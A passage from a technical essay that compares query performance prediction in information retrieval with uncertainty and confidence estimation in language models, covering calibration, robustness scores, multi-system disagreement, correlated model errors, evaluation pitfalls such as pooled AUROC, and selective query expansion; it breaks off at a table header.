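Language models changed in a similar way when developers began turning them into assistants. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and it scores best if its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. In post-training, developers instead reward answers that people prefer or that a checker marks as right. This can push most of the probability onto one answer, even on questions the model often gets wrong.

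In the best-known example, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that post-training raised GPT-4's calibration error on a set of multiple-choice exam questions from 0.007 to 0.074. GPT-4 is several generations old, but the result is still important because it showed that a more useful model can have less accurate probabilities.

NQC stopped ranking queries correctly on some neural engines, whereas the GPT-4 figures show a loss of calibration. A model can lose calibration and still give its right answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones, and in that case the repair is easy. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that dividing their post-trained models' raw scores by 2.5, before converting them to probabilities, largely restored calibration. If two options have raw scores of 8 and 4, this lowers the first option's probability from 0.98 to 0.83. When every question has two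 options, the division doesn't change which questions have the highest confidence. Rescaling couldn't help NQC in this way when its correlation is close to zero.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, changed the meaning of token probabilities again. Once the working contains "so the answer is 42", the model gives "42" a probability near 1 in its final answer, whether or not the working was right. The answer's probability, which was informative when models answered directly, then mostly measures copying. The token probabilities in the working can be used instead, but most of those tokens have little to do with whether the answer is right.

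The evidence on reasoning models' stated confidence is more encouraging. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) compared six reasoning models with similar models that don't reason at length, using six sets of questions, and found that the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. But *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that training a model to reason by rewarding only right answers made its calibration worse. Adding a Brier score penalty for misplaced confidence improved calibration without reducing accuracy. Both papers can be right, because the first compares separate models and the second compares ways of training one model. Bhattacharyya's team still found overconfidence in the models it tested in 2026.

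### Moving an uncertainty method to new questions or models

The performance of uncertainty methods also varies between sets of questions, much as NQC's varies between collections. Semantic entropy did well in its original tests but poorly on questions about popular misconceptions, and reported effort was more useful on reasoning tasks than on factual recall. A method chosen on one kind of question could therefore be the wrong one for another. The model matters too, since Internal Confidence was clearly the best method on average for Qwen but not for Phi.

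Trained methods have the same strengths and weaknesses as their counterparts in search. Probes did far better than semantic entropy on the popular misconceptions, so training on known results recovered much of what the untrained method missed. But *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found that probes trained to detect errors on one dataset often failed on others, and did better when the two datasets needed similar skills. Probes that read only the question have a similar limit. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), those trained on trivia also worked on other factual questions, but not on mathematics.

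Training a predictor for a language model takes fewer labels than training one for a search engine, at least for short factual questions. One reference answer is enough to mark a model's answer right or wrong, while a reliable average precision for a single query can take hundreds of relevance judgments. Developers can also reuse the reference answer for the next model. But a probe is trained on one model's internal states, so whenever the developer releases a new version, someone has to collect and mark that version's answers and train a new probe.

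## Rewording the question and comparing several systems

Retrieval scores and token probabilities describe a single run. One can also rerun the search after changing, say, the documents, the query or the engine, and check whether the results stay similar. Sampling one language model repeatedly is a limited version of this test, because it varies only the random choices, not the question or the model.

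### Changing the documents

Researchers who searched scanned pages and transcribed speech, which are full of recognition errors, noticed that the better ranking methods were also less disturbed by the errors. Ordinary documents contain a kind of noise too, since an author could add or drop a few words without changing the meaning. This led to a predictor called the robustness score, which Zhou and Croft, in *Measuring Ranked List Robustness for Query Performance Prediction* (2007), calculate as follows:

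1. The engine runs the query, and the method keeps the first 50 documents.
2. The method makes an altered copy of each document by changing how often the query's words occur. If a word occurs twice, its new count is a random draw from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2. The draw is 0 about 14% of the time, 1 or 2 about 54% of the time, and higher otherwise. All other words stay the same.
3. The engine ranks the copies for the same query, and the method calculates the Spearman correlation between the old order and the new one.
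4. The method repeats this 100 times and takes the average.

A low score means that small changes reorder the documents, so the original order was close to arbitrary. Documents are easiest to reorder when their scores are nearly equal, so the method probably captures some of the same information as NQC.

On six TREC collections, the robustness score's linear correlation with average precision (AP) ranged from 0.30 to 0.61 and was higher than the clarity score's on all six. When measured by Kendall's tau, the clarity score's correlation was slightly higher on two of them.

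The robustness score did badly when the user wanted one particular page. Zhou's example is someone typing "TREC proceedings" to find the page that contains them. On two sets of such queries, the correlations were negative, at −0.37 and −0.16. Zhou and Croft's explanation is that several documents staying near the top is a good sign when many documents are relevant, but when only one page is right, the others compete with it for the top position. They therefore also counted how often the first document stayed first, which gave positive correlations of 0.440 and 0.386. A short factual question to a language model is more like the search for one page, so the test should be whether the answer itself changes.

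### Changing the query

In *Query Performance Prediction in Web Search Environments* (2007), Zhou and Croft also tried to recover the query from its results. Their method, query feedback, finds the 20 words that most distinguish the results from the whole collection, much as the clarity score does. It then searches again with those words, weighted by how distinctive they are, and counts how many of the top documents are the same as before.

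For "prostate cancer treatments", which had an AP of 0.49, the five most distinctive words were "prostate", "cancer", "treatment", "men" and "therapy". For "Cruise ship damage sea life", which had an AP of 0.08, they were "cruise", "ship", "vessel", "sea" and "passenger". None of these last five words refers to damage, so a search with them would probably find ordinary articles about cruises.

On 100 queries over US government web pages, query feedback had a linear correlation of 0.480 with AP, compared with 0.333 for clarity. On 50 later queries, the correlations were 0.422 and 0.076. Combining query feedback with WIG, the predictor based on the top scores, raised the correlation from 0.480 to 0.637 on the first set and from 0.422 to 0.511 on the second. On the 249 news topics of the Robust track, query feedback and clarity tied at 0.464. Clarity fails to detect results that are consistent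 but off the subject, such as those for "Multiport Communications Interface", and query feedback probably does too.

IBM's method from the Robust track compares the results of the full query with those of its individual keywords. The Chunnel query failed because its common words dominated the results at the expense of the tunnel. Yom-Tov and colleagues describe a second pattern, in which each word contributes only a few documents to the results. Their example is a query for accounts of "selfless heroic acts by individuals or small groups", and no set of its keywords occurs together in the relevant documents.

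When the IBM team tested each topic with a predictor trained on other topics, Kendall's tau for full-sentence queries was 0.357 on news articles but only 0.093 on web pages. Training and testing on both collections together gave a tau of 0.421. The team credits the extra training data, though some of the gain may come from differences between the two collections that the predictor picked up.

One can also reword the whole query. *RAQG-QPP* takes rewordings from a log of past searches, first by finding similar queries. For "how are some sharks warm blooded?", the closest match was "are snakes warm blooded or cold blooded", which has similar wording but is about the wrong animal. The method then uses the documents relevant to such queries to find more past queries, including one about whale sharks. A language model can use these real queries as examples for writing new ones. Without examples,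 it turned "lps laws definition" into "Limited Power of Sale laws: a detailed explanation", which looks more like a title than a search.

The method averages the prediction for the original question with the predictions for its rewordings, rather than measuring whether the rewordings agree. It gives more weight to rewordings that find similar documents. For pipelines in which a neural model reorders the results, the method was up to 30% more accurate than the best earlier method based on rewordings.

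### Asking several search engines

In *Query Hardness Estimation Using Jensen-Shannon Divergence Among Multiple Scoring Functions* (2007), Aslam and Pavlu kept the query and documents fixed and varied the search engine. They expected different engines to return similar results for easy queries and different results for hard ones.

Their method gives each of the top *c* documents in a list a weight that depends on its rank *r*:

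weight(r) = (1/2c) × (1 + 1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/c)

The weights add to 1. With 20 documents, the first gets 11.5% and the last 2.6%, so a difference at the top of the list counts more. The method then averages the engines' weights for each document and uses relative entropy, as the clarity score does, to measure how far each engine's weights are from that average. The mean of these distances is the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

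Suppose two engines each return three documents, weighted 0.47, 0.31 and 0.22. If the lists differ only in the third document, the divergence is 0.22 bits. If they differ only in the first, it is 0.47 bits, and if they share no documents, it is 1 bit.

Aslam and Pavlu tested this on randomly chosen engines, using results that research groups had submitted to TREC. The table gives linear correlations with AP, with signs set so that higher is better. The figures for clarity and robustness come from Zhou and Croft. They predicted the performance of their own engine, while Aslam and Pavlu predicted that of the engine with the median score at TREC.

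| Queries | Clarity | Robustness | Disagreement, 2 engines | Disagreement, 10 engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, TREC-5 | 0.366 | 0.454 | 0.425 | 0.556 |
| News, Robust track | 0.507 | 0.550 | 0.542 | 0.659 |
| Government web pages, 2004 | 0.305 | 0.341 | 0.435 | 0.566 |
| Government web pages, 2005 | 0.206 | 0.301 | 0.338 | 0.524 |

Disagreement between two engines was about as informative as the robustness score, and disagreement among ten was clearly more informative, with the largest advantage on web pages. The gains shrank after about ten engines. Disagreement usually predicted the engines' average performance better than the median engine's. With ten engines, Kendall's tau ranged from 0.41 to 0.60 for the average and from 0.33 to 0.55 for the median engine. This difference makes sense if disagreement mostly reflects difficulties that the engines share.

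### Rewording a prompt and asking other models

Language model researchers have tried both kinds of change. In *SPUQ*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reworded each prompt, collected an answer to every version and measured how well the answers agreed. Adding the rewordings to ordinary sampling halved calibration error on average. Rewording can expose a model's habitual responses, much as Ding's shuffling of the answer options did.

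Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) found that some of the wrong answers a model repeats change when the question is reworded, while others can be detected only by comparing them with a different model's answer. Their method, *SAC3*, therefore checks the original answer against answers to reworded questions and answers from a second model.

In one method from *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024), another model writes a passage that supports a different answer, and the first model declines to answer if the passage makes it change its answer. This method resembles the robustness score more than ordinary sampling does, because it tests whether an answer stays the same when the input is disturbed. The paper's best methods improved decisions about when to decline by up to 19.3% over the strongest alternative.

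A second model can help detect the repeated errors that semantic entropy misses. Tan and colleagues observed that when one model gives the same wrong answer every time, another model often gives a different answer. They trained a probe on the internal states of both models, and it detected these errors better than a probe on the first model alone.

### When systems fail for the same reason

All these comparisons depend on systems failing differently. In the summer of 2003, NIST organised a six-week workshop on Reliable Information Access to find out why searches fail. The participants took one set of results from each of six search systems and, for 45 topics, read what each system had returned and missed. This took 11 to 40 person-hours per topic.

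Harman and Buckley (2004), in *The NRRC Reliable Information Access (RIA) Workshop*, report that on 39 of the 45 topics, every system failed for the same reasons, though to different extents. The systems generally returned different documents, but their top documents all missed the same aspect of the topic. This happened even though the organisers had favoured topics on which the systems' scores differed widely, which should have made failures peculiar to one system easier to find.

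In a separate experiment, the systems expanded queries using the same documents, and the words they added generally overlapped by only 15% to 25%. Yet they all relied on matching words in some form, which gave them similar weaknesses.

The workshop's finding is compatible with Aslam and Pavlu's, because engines that fail for the same reason can still return different results. Suppose several engines fail to account for the tunnel in the Chunnel query. The collection has thousands of articles about the British economy, and each engine can rank different ones first, so the engines disagree despite making the same mistake. Language models have much less room to differ on a factual question, because it may have only one or two plausible wrong answers.

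*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models choose the same wrong answer and covers more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

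*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone. It found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Both papers rely heavily on multiple-choice questions, so errors in longer or open answers may be less alike.

This invented example shows how correlated errors affect a comparison of two models. Each model is right on 70% of questions, and each question has one right answer. In the first column, the models' errors are independent, and when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer a third of the time. In the second column, they are more often wrong on the same questions, and when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

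| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 9% | 20% |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 3% | 12% |
| First model's errors that disagreement reveals | 90% | 60% |
| Chance that the first model is right if they agree | 94% | 83% |
| Chance that the first model is wrong if they disagree | 56% | 64% |

When two models' errors are correlated, their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, and more errors go unnoticed. But their disagreement becomes a slightly better warning that the first model is wrong, because the second is less often wrong on questions the first gets right. A system can therefore use disagreement as a reason to check an answer, but it shouldn't count agreement as verification.

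Choosing a second model from another developer should help, though less among the most accurate models. A much weaker second model would disagree more often, but many of those disagreements would come from its own mistakes.

### What the extra runs cost

The methods differ greatly in how much work they add:

| Method | Extra work for each question |
|---|---|
| Robustness score | 100 re-rankings of 50 documents already found |
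| Query feedback | One more search |
| IBM's comparison of keywords | One search for each keyword and related pair |
| Several search engines | One search on each extra engine |
| Rewording a prompt | Writing the rewordings and answering each one |
| Several language models | One answer from each extra model |

A search engine can do most of this with little extra computation. It can compute the robustness score without going back to the full collection, and the IBM team pointed out that an engine produces most of the data the team's method needs while running the original query. Using ten engines is less practical because each needs its own index, or at least its own way of scoring the documents.

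An extra answer from a language model costs about as much as the first, or more if it comes from a larger model. Adding ten rewordings of a question therefore multiplies the cost by more than ten, and each answer is slow if the model reasons at length.

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, sampled the first model repeatedly and consulted a second model only when agreement among the samples was neither clearly high nor clearly low. This saves many runs but skips answers that the first model repeats every time, including the errors for which a second model would be most useful.

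### Questions that no system can answer

Every system fails on a query if the collection contains no relevant document. In 2005, IBM's team trained decision trees to detect these queries, which it called missing content queries. It created examples by deleting the relevant documents for 166 TREC queries. The trees' inputs were the same kind of overlaps between the full query and its keywords.

The detector did poorly by itself because it confused missing content with easy queries, which apparently produced similar patterns of overlap. It did much better when the team first used the ordinary difficulty predictor to remove queries that looked easy. Deleting the documents judged relevant made the test somewhat artificial, since relevant documents that nobody had judged may have remained.

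For a language model, missing content can mean that the model hasn't learned a known fact or that the question has no answer. When the model hasn't learned a fact, its guesses often vary, so sampling several answers can reveal the problem. A question may have no answer because it has a false premise, leaves out something necessary or asks about something nobody knows. Comparing answers is less dependable for these questions. For example, every answer may repeat the false premise and give the same details.

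*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions, many of which had no definite answer. The researchers made some of these by removing necessary information from mathematics and science test questions, much as IBM had removed the relevant documents. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at declining on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training focuses on. Instructing models to decline when appropriate helped but did not solve the problem.

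Developers have since released much stronger models. Bhattacharyya's team let newer models decline hard questions, but those questions had answers, so the models only had to judge whether they could answer correctly. To recognise an unanswerable question, a model must also notice what is wrong with it, and the right response depends on the problem. A search engine with no relevant documents could try another collection, while a chatbot could correct a false premise or ask for a missing detail.

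## Telling a hard question from a badly worded one

A search can fail because the query is badly worded, or because the information need is hard to satisfy whatever the wording. Rephrasing helps only in the first case. Most QPP tests can't distinguish the two, because TREC topics usually come with one query each, so the wording and the topic change together.

Suppose a predictor gives 0.8 to every wording of an easy topic and 0.2 to every wording of a hard one. It would look excellent in a test with one query per topic, but a test with several would show that it is useless for choosing between wordings of the same topic.

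### One hundred tasks and 58 wordings of each

Thomas and colleagues separated the two effects with UQV100, a collection of 100 search tasks with an average of 58 wordings each. They obtained results from five engines and calculated average precision (AP) for each of the 28,869 combinations of task, wording and engine. They then tested six pre-retrieval predictors, including the highest IDF, SCQ and VAR of any word in the query.

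SCQ did best. Its linear correlation with AP across all the combinations was 0.42, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. But when the team compared only different wordings of one task on one engine, the average correlation was 0.17, which accounts for about 3%. Most of SCQ's apparent success came from identifying easy tasks. Five of the six predictors correlated more strongly with a task's median AP than with the AP of the individual query.

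The team also fitted a linear model that predicted AP from the task, the engine and all six predictors. For each factor, the team reported partial eta squared, which is the share that factor explains of the variation the other factors leave unexplained. It was 0.61 for the task, 0.02 for SCQ and 0.01 for the engine.

A more practical test used the predictors to choose the better of two wordings for the same task and engine. Across 916,371 such pairs, the best predictors were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even when the choice mattered, with AP scores at least 0.2 apart, the best predictor, VAR, was right only 63% of the time.

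There had been a warning in 2002, when Cronen-Townsend's team compared only different wordings of the same topic and the clarity score's correlation fell sharply. But few test collections had more than one query per topic, so most evaluations couldn't make this comparison.

Whether it matters to confuse a hard question with a badly worded one depends on the use. A search engine that spends extra computation on queries predicted to fail wastes it on tasks that are hard in any wording. A user with a badly worded query needs different advice from a user with a hard task. Knowing that a task is hard doesn't help a program choose between wordings of it.

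### Changing the engine instead of the wording

Scholer and Garcia had earlier used 234 runs from two TREC tracks to show that comparisons between predictors also depend on the engine. According to Thomas and colleagues, changing the engine changed which of two predictors had the higher Kendall's tau 14–41% of the time. A study that uses one engine can therefore easily identify the wrong predictor as better. Uncertainty methods for language models have the same problem. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found that the ranking of methods depended mostly on the dataset, but that changing the model could also change which method was most informative.

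Santra, Basuchowdhuri and Ganguly (2026), in *Breaking Flat*, proposed testing how well predictors can tell which queries a given engine will do well on, and which engine will do best on a given query. They tried 13 predictors and eight engines on the 97 queries from TREC's 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks. The table gives Kendall's tau with AP for three of the predictors.

| Predictor | One engine, different queries | One query, different engines | All query–engine pairs together |
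|---|---|---|---|
| NQC | 0.381 | 0.085 | 0.109 |
| WIG | 0.125 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| BERT-QPP | 0.209 | 0.117 | 0.207 |

Ignoring ties, NQC put about 69% of pairs of queries in the right order but only 54% of pairs of engines. BERT-QPP was the best of the 13 predictors at comparing engines, and it ordered 56% of pairs correctly. The predictors' results on the two tasks were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

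The team expected engines to be harder to compare because they often return many of the same documents for a query. Another likely reason is that engines score documents on different scales, so a predictor such as NQC may rate the same engine higher every time. This happened when Chifu's team used predictions to choose between two engines. NQC's 0.381 is also hard to reconcile with Chifu's results, which showed no correlation between NQC and BM25's quality on the same 97 queries.

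### Choosing among a language model's rewordings

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from documents that a search step fetches. The system can reword the user's question in many ways, but searching and answering with every version takes a lot of computation. *Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?* (Arabzadeh, Drozdov et al., 2026) tested whether predictors could pick the version to run.

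GPT-4o wrote 30 variants of each of 56 questions, five with each of six rewriting methods. Some methods added related terms, while others used an imagined answer as the search query. Human assessors had listed the facts a good answer should contain, and the scores below measure how well the final answers covered them. The third row uses whichever predictor did best with each engine.

| Query used | BM25 | Dense engine |
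|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0.273 | 0.377 |
| Best single rewriting method, every time | 0.371 | 0.401 |
| Variant with the highest prediction | 0.398 | 0.421 |
| Best variant, chosen with the true scores | 0.511 | 0.533 |

The predictors chose variants that gave clearly better answers than the original question, but much of the gain came from rewriting the question at all. With BM25, using one rewriting method every time would have achieved 0.098 of the 0.125 improvement. The paper's tables don't include a randomly chosen variant, which would have shown how much the predictors' choice added. Their advantage over the best rewriting method, 0.027 and 0.020, is small for 56 questions and comes from the best of 25 versions of the predictors, so some of it may be luck.

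This doesn't overturn the 2017 result. Across the variants of a question, no predictor's correlation with answer quality was above 0.25 for BM25 or 0.16 for the dense engine. For search quality, which is closer to what Thomas's team measured, no pre-retrieval predictor had a correlation above 0.10. SCQ, the best predictor in 2017, had a correlation of 0.045 for BM25 and −0.047 for the dense engine.

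The 2026 test also covered post-retrieval predictors, which Thomas's team hadn't tried. One of them, NQC, reached a correlation of 0.33 with the dense engine's search quality, so it was of some use for comparing variants. But its correlation with the quality of the final answers was −0.04.

### Whether confidence reflects the model or the question

A language model's confidence score has the same ambiguity. It may reflect what this model knows, or only how hard the question is for any model.

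Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well a model's errors can be predicted from the question alone. They turned each question into a vector with sBERT, a small text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier to predict from the vector whether a Llama model with 8 billion parameters would answer correctly. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. The encoder contains nothing about Llama and few facts, so the classifier must have relied mainly on things like the question's subject and form. For example, a yes-or-no question is easier to get right by guessing.

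The text encoder's 0.83 came from ParaRel, a set of factual questions on which Llama got nearly everything right in some subjects and nearly everything wrong in others. A probe that read Llama's internal states scored only slightly higher, at 0.888. When the team trained both on some subjects and tested them on others, the probe fell to 0.703 and the text encoder to 0.576. The probe had therefore picked up something about Llama itself, but much less than one would infer from its original score.

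In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model predicts its own mistakes better than other models do. They trained a Llama model and a Qwen model of similar size to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer it correctly. The questions came from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always said "correct" would apparently have done just as well.

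The team got a more informative result when it trained a smaller Qwen model to judge answers, once on a record of the model's own successes and failures and once on the records of eight models. On the Qwen model's own answers, the first version had an AUROC of 0.835 and the second 0.867. Other models' mistakes seem to have helped it recognise its own, although the second version also had about eight times as many training examples.

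*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models do have some special access to their own knowledge. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal states or another model's. On the full test sets, a model's own states gave no consistent advantage. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. On those questions, correctly predicting one model's result also predicts the other's.

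The team therefore tested the same probes on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own states now gave better predictions in all nine comparisons, but the gain closed only about 5% of the gap to a perfect AUROC. On mathematics questions, they gave no advantage. This makes sense if models differ mainly in which facts they have learned, while a hard mathematics problem tends to be hard for all of them.

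Even the 5% may overestimate how much a model's own states add. On these questions the two models always get opposite results, so any information in the other model's states about its own success would predict the wrong result for the first model.

Evidence on whether models can describe themselves accurately is also mixed. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort, 2026) compared what models said they would do, for example when a user pushed back, with what they did. The correlation was 0.04, or 0.24 if the models saw the exact test items. Asking the models how capable AI agents in general would behave worked just as well, at 0.28. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) likewise found that models predicted themselves no better than the similarity between models would lead one to expect. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation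 of its own answer helped predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. These studies are mostly about behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence on whether a model can tell when it is wrong.

### How pooling flatters a confidence score

Researchers often test a confidence score on a mixture of easy and hard questions, which can make a nearly useless score look accurate. Suppose someone combines two datasets of 100 questions each, and a model answers 90% of the first correctly and 10% of the second. The confidence score only recognises which dataset a question comes from. It gives 1 to every question in the easy set and 0 to every question in the hard set. AUROC compares each of the 100 right answers with each of the 100 wrong ones:

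| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy set | Hard set | 90 × 90 = 8,100 | Right answer |
| Easy set | Easy set | 90 × 10 = 900 | Tie |
| Hard set | Hard set | 10 × 90 = 900 | Tie |
| Hard set | Easy set | 10 × 10 = 100 | Wrong answer |

Ties count as half, so the pooled AUROC is (8,100 + 900)/10,000 = 0.90. Within each dataset it is 0.50, the same as guessing. A better method might have an AUROC of 0.70 within both datasets. If its scores for right answers had the same distribution in both, and so did its scores for wrong answers, its pooled AUROC would also be 0.70, making it look much worse than the useless score. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) links this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within each group.

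The trap also exists inside a single dataset, because some of its questions are easier than others. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula for tests in which a model answers each question several times:

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between questions)

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same question. If the model answers each question only once, λ is 0, and even a very high AUROC can't show that the score detects anything beyond difficulty. Any method that gives one score per question, such as P(IK), Internal Confidence or semantic entropy, has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 within questions.

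Bulut then reconstructed a published kind of probe that reads a model's internal states after the first few tokens of its reasoning and predicts whether it will succeed. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.849 pooled across problems but 0.496 within problems. On 192,000 answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, an estimate of each problem's difficulty reached an AUROC of 0.873 without using the reasoning.

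Scores taken later in a response can give more information about whether that particular answer is right. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested four measures based on token probabilities with five reasoning models. For every pairing of measure and model, the measure was better at identifying which questions the model usually got right than at picking out the right answers to a given question. Information about difficulty appeared early in a response, while the weaker information about correctness was mostly near the end. This fits Bulut's result, since four tokens into the reasoning the model has written almost nothing that could be right or wrong.

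Stated confidence does even better. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared right and wrong attempts only at the same level of difficulty. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.74 across nine benchmarks and four models, so difficulty alone can't explain how well it separates right attempts from wrong ones.

### When the marks are wrong

Faulty marking can also make a confidence score look better than it is. This can happen when answers are marked by how many words they share with a reference answer. *Semantic Volume* (2025), for example, counted an answer as wrong if its ROUGE-L score was below 0.3. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between. The score is usually the harmonic mean of the shares of the two texts that this sequence makes up.

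If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1. The answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 and counts as wrong, because the matching word is all of the reference but only one of the answer's six words. Long references cause the opposite error. If the reference is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney" scores 0.83 and counts as right.

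When the references are short, such marking tends to count long answers as wrong. Long answers also have low whole-answer probabilities, so this confidence score would seem to predict errors even if it measured only length. Marking errors that depend on length can therefore raise a method's AUROC, unlike random marking errors.

Incomplete answer keys can have a similar effect. Seo and colleagues cite a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field whose key lists only physics. Bernoulli was also a mathematician, so "mathematics" is correct but gets marked wrong. If such gaps are more common in some subjects, a trained predictor can learn which subjects have bad keys and get credit for detecting errors.

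A baseline that reads only the text, like Seo's encoder, can expose some of these shortcuts. *PARALLAX* (2026) ran this check on methods that had detected false answers with AUROCs above 0.85. One of them did worse than the text-only baseline on two datasets.

### Separating the question, the wording and the model

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2017 experiment in full for language models. Doing so would require many questions, many wordings of each, several models and a confidence score for every answer. The results would be useful because different causes of failure need different fixes. A question that is hard for every model may need an outside source, a badly worded question needs rephrasing, and a gap in one model's knowledge needs a different model.

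Three studies from 2026 did parts of this. *Brittlebench* split the variation in correctness among the question, changes to the prompt and repeated runs, but did not include the model. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* included the model, the question, the prompt's wording and repeated runs. *Knowledge without Wisdom* crossed models and prompts with classroom transcripts and the criteria for rating them, but it analysed errors in ratings of teaching, which have no simple right answer. All three examined why results vary, but Thomas's team also asked how much of the variation a predictor could explain.

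The closest work on confidence is *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026), which measured a problem's difficulty by the share of models that got it wrong. Semantic entropy, solution length and disagreement between answers to reworded versions all correlated moderately with difficulty, while average token entropy correlated much more weakly. So some of the signals used to detect one model's uncertainty are also related to how often other models get a problem wrong.

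In one example, a model correctly chose option E on a problem that 75% of the models got wrong. The researchers then changed the problem in seven ways that kept its meaning, such as putting the answer options in a table or translating it into Chinese. The model chose E twice, chose A three times, and gave no readable answer twice. Its first answer may have been partly luck, but one example can't show whether the wording or the problem itself caused the answers to vary. That would require comparing the same rewordings across many problems and models.

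## How accurate a prediction must be before it is useful

A correlation doesn't show whether a prediction is accurate enough to be useful. Testing that means putting the predictor into a working system and checking whether the results improve. Search researchers tried this early on with query expansion, which raised the average score in the Kwok team's tests but made more searches fail. They used predictors to expand only the queries that should benefit, an approach called selective query expansion.

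### Small gains from selective expansion

In *A Language Modeling Framework for Selective Query Expansion*, Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft tested three ways to choose which queries to expand. The first skipped expansion for queries with a high clarity score, which were expected to do well without it. The second skipped it when expansion replaced most of the top 100 documents. The third skipped it when the vocabulary of the results before and after expansion suggested that the subject had changed. The table gives mean average precision (MAP).

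| Queries | Expand all | Clarity | Shared documents | Vocabulary | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-5 | 0.161 | 0.156 | 0.153 | 0.164 | 0.184 |
| TREC-6 | 0.201 | 0.217 | 0.214 | 0.212 | 0.247 |
| TREC-7 | 0.252 | 0.223 | 0.201 | 0.221 | 0.271 |
| TREC-8 | 0.272 | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.276 | 0.301 |

The team preferred the vocabulary method. Its largest gain, from 0.201 to 0.212, was less than a quarter of what a perfect choice would have added. On TREC-7 all three methods did worse than expanding every query, even though the team had set the cut-offs using the relevance judgments for the same queries. Expansion hurt "supercritical fluids" and helped "salvaging, shipwreck, treasure", but the clarity score couldn't separate the two.

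Other groups had similar results. *Query Performance Prediction* (Hauff, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2010) lists one method that raised MAP from 0.252 to 0.256 and another, from IBM, that raised it by 0.001. A third method raised it from 0.220 to 0.236 on one set of queries and made no difference on another.

These groups disagreed about which queries not to expand. The clarity method skipped queries predicted to do well, while IBM skipped those predicted to do badly, because their first results would supply irrelevant words. There is evidence for both choices. Some studies found that expansion hurts only the worst queries, and others found that it also hurts the very best, because the extra words dilute their good results.

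### Simulating predictors of every accuracy

Hauff and colleagues asked how high a correlation has to be before selective expansion works. They first used 18 imaginary queries to show that the correlation alone can be badly misleading. In their example, expansion helps the best 12 queries and hurts the worst six, so the system expands the 12 with the highest predictions.

| Predicted ranking | Kendall's tau | Wrong decisions |
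|---|---|---|
| First | −0.06 | 0 |
| Second | 0.53 | 12 |
| Third | 0.49 | 4 |

Rankings that fit the first two rows are easy to construct. Eighteen queries make 153 pairs. If a ranking keeps queries 1 to 12 ahead of 13 to 18 but reverses the order inside each group, it gets 81 pairs wrong and 72 right, so tau is (72 − 81)/153, or −0.06. The system still expands exactly the right queries. If a ranking instead leaves queries 1 to 6 in place but puts 13 to 18 ahead of 7 to 12, it gets only 36 pairs wrong, and tau is 0.53. The system then expands queries 13 to 18 instead of 7 to 12, so six of the twelve queries it expands are wrong.

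One predictor therefore says little about what a given tau is worth, and no real predictor was accurate enough to test the high values. The team simulated them instead:

1. It took the average precision (AP) scores of real TREC runs as the results without expansion.
2. It generated expanded results in which the better queries gained and the worse ones lost, with MAP rising by 15–30% overall.
3. It shuffled the true ranking of the queries to make 1,000 predicted rankings at each of 16 levels of tau, from 0.1 to 0.9.
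4. It expanded the queries with the highest predictions and compared MAP with that of expanding everything. With 500 pairs of runs, this made 500,000 trials at each level.

The table gives the lowest tau at which selective expansion won in a quarter, half and three quarters of the trials. It covers 50 queries, of which the better half should gain from expansion. In the lower rows, expansion hurt some queries that were supposed to gain.

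| Queries that break the assumption | Wins in 25% | Wins in 50% | Wins in 75% |
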